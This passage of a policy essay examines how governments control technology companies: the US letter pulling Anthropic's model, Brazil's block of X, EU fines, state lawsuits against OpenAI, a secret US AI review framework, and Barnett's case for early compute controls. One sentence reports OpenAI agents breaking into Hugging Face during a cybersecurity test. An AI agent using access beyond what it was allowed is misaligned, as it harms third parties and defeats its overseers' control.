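Two think tanks that disagree about much else both describe the result as licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, which generally favours light regulation of technology, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, reaches the same conclusion. Two cases in one month are limited evidence of a licensing system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with officials. Still, the government's request did delay the launch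 by 13 days.

An ordinary licensing law would probably have bothered the companies less, since it would have specified the standard they had to meet and where they could appeal.

### Brazil shuts down X

In April 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court opened an investigation of Elon Musk, who had threatened to ignore the court's orders to block accounts on X. Moraes said the accounts spread disinformation and attacked democracy. X closed its Brazilian office in August, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative. Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating there to have a representative whom the courts can hold responsible. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one, and when it didn't, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block X nationwide.

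Musk called the judge a dictator, but X gave in within a month. It blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid fines of about $5 million. Brazilians got the service back on 8 October, after 39 days. Moraes had also frozen the local bank accounts of Starlink, a separate company with shareholders besides Musk. Starlink first refused to block X for its Brazilian customers, then obeyed.

Musk's control over satellites and a social network didn't let him defy Brazil, which was prepared to block them. Brazil could risk this because people who lost X could use other social networks, while Ukraine's army can't do without Starlink.

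The case is a less clear example of democratic control. Moraes had issued many of the blocking orders in secret, so the public couldn't judge whether the accounts deserved to be blocked. He also threatened ordinary Brazilians with fines of almost $9,000 a day if they used a VPN to reach X. But a panel of five judges, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the ban within three days, and X knew what it had to do to end it.

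### Fines in Europe

The European Commission has fined several platforms under the laws that Schaake called steps in the right direction. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. Apple had stopped app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta had made users either pay or let it use their combined personal data for advertising. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, partly because X's blue tick misled people about which accounts it had verified.

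These sums are small for such companies. Meta's fine equalled about half a day of its revenue, although the law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover. The changes that came with the fines probably matter more. Meta agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026, and Apple changed its rules for developers while appealing against its fine.

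The Commission is an executive too, and voters don't elect it directly. But it was applying laws that an elected parliament and the member states had passed in public. It had to send the companies its preliminary findings and consider their replies, and they can ask a court to annul the decision. It therefore matters less whether an executive makes the decision than whether other institutions wrote the rule and can review how it is applied.

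The US government has resisted European tech rules more than the companies could alone. Companies asked for help against those rules, as Zuckerberg did, but only a government can refuse an official a visa. Weeks after the fine on X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, who had helped create the Digital Services Act as a European commissioner, from entering the country.

### The states take OpenAI to court

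American states can act against AI companies without waiting for Congress. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

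California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. California argues that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

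No court has decided these cases, so they don't yet show that a state can make OpenAI change anything. The October suits rest largely on a claim that the company misled its customers, so they resemble the approach Dickinson prefers to special technology laws. A lawsuit can make OpenAI hand over internal documents, including records officials would otherwise not know about. But OpenAI may release several new models before a judge decides whether the safeguards on an old one were adequate.

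### State control and democratic control

Companies that obey such orders are not sovereign in the strong sense that Bremmer once suggested. Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars and had hundreds of millions of users, yet it disabled its best product in an evening because of a letter with a doubtful legal basis. This shows that the American government, at least, is stronger than the country's companies. It does not address Schaake's main complaint, which is that decisions escape public control, because decisions made inside a government can escape it too.

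The letter to Anthropic does badly on the accountability test. The government didn't publish it, and it became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy four days later. Kessler told the House hearing that such letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Gregory Meeks, the committee's leading Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

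The administration has been even more secretive about the voluntary process. It finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

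*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) found that they revealed the evaluation framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October officials refused to release any of the 30 further records they had found. The refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

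The 30 records total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Protect Democracy had also asked which organisations were trusted partners and what legal authority the government was relying on.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its tests of models' hacking ability, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses officials worry about. But the government can explain its legal authority and its appeals process without revealing the tests.

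Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, warns that under secret rules, officials could give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened. But the administration had already called Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Rozenshtein writes that the administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Without published criteria, it's impossible to tell whether officials treated Anthropic differently because Fable was more dangerous or because they disliked the company.

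Congress could keep the power to stop a dangerous model and add the missing controls. Conner proposes a temporary presidential power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had similarly asked that the government be able to block a model after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Companies have an obvious interest in a process they can influence, but this proposal would also help the public check what officials do.

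Even such a law would be written by lawmakers who answer only to Americans. Users everywhere lost access to Fable for 18 days, and some European lawmakers concluded that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology that Europe depended on.

### Could governments lose this power?

The letter to Anthropic worked partly because Fable ran on computers the company controlled. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI if they wait too long. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. His argument applies even to governments that don't share that fear today but want the option of acting on it later.

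He defines restraint as an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of computing power. States would move AI chips into large data centres and let rivals verify what happens there. The plan focuses on training because training is easier to detect than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model.

Better training methods are one way to lose this option. They reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, by estimates that range from 3 to 60 times a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and inspectors can't reliably find clusters of fewer than 100. If better methods reduce the requirement r times a year, hidden training becomes possible after

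ln(100,000 / 100) / ln(r) years

This gives a little over six years if r is 3, and about 20 months if r is 60. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the methods work equally well on small clusters and that the chips don't improve. But the range explains why Barnett doubts anyone can say when it will be too late.

Chips may also spread to places where nobody tracks them, and a finished model is hard to get rid of. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a foreign government that it had done so. Barnett therefore thinks creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

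He treats companies' influence as a smaller problem. He expects them to lobby against restraint, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI, but he considers their influence reversible and thinks it mainly makes society more dependent on AI and states less willing to accept inspections. So a government could lose this power without any company gaining it. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that even the developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. Nobody could then obey a letter like the one Anthropic received.

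The technical steps are the strongest part of the argument, and the events of June fit them. The government could recall a model only because its developer still had sole control of it. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that the law is also an obstacle to controlling models with published weights, because recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

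The claim that company influence is reversible has much less support. Barnett gives it one paragraph, which explains why companies would lobby but not how a government would free itself from their influence. If Schaake is right that dependence on suppliers gradually destroys a government's expertise, the companies' influence may be hard to undo. Barnett's definition of restraint is also very strict. A government that couldn't verify a worldwide ban could still fine a company, sue it or stop it from selling a model at home, and Barnett accepts that his analysis is less useful for such rules.

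Since he can't identify a point of no return, he recommends that governments act early. They should track chips, keep chip production in few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, make developers report their models' abilities, and talk to rivals. He thinks the burden would be relatively small now, but it could be greater in a country where the executive already gives secret orders. New chips, for example, would have to prove their location to work, so whoever ran that system might be able to stop a disfavoured company's computers as well as dangerous training. Lawmakers creating such a system would need to specify who may use it and which court can overrule them.
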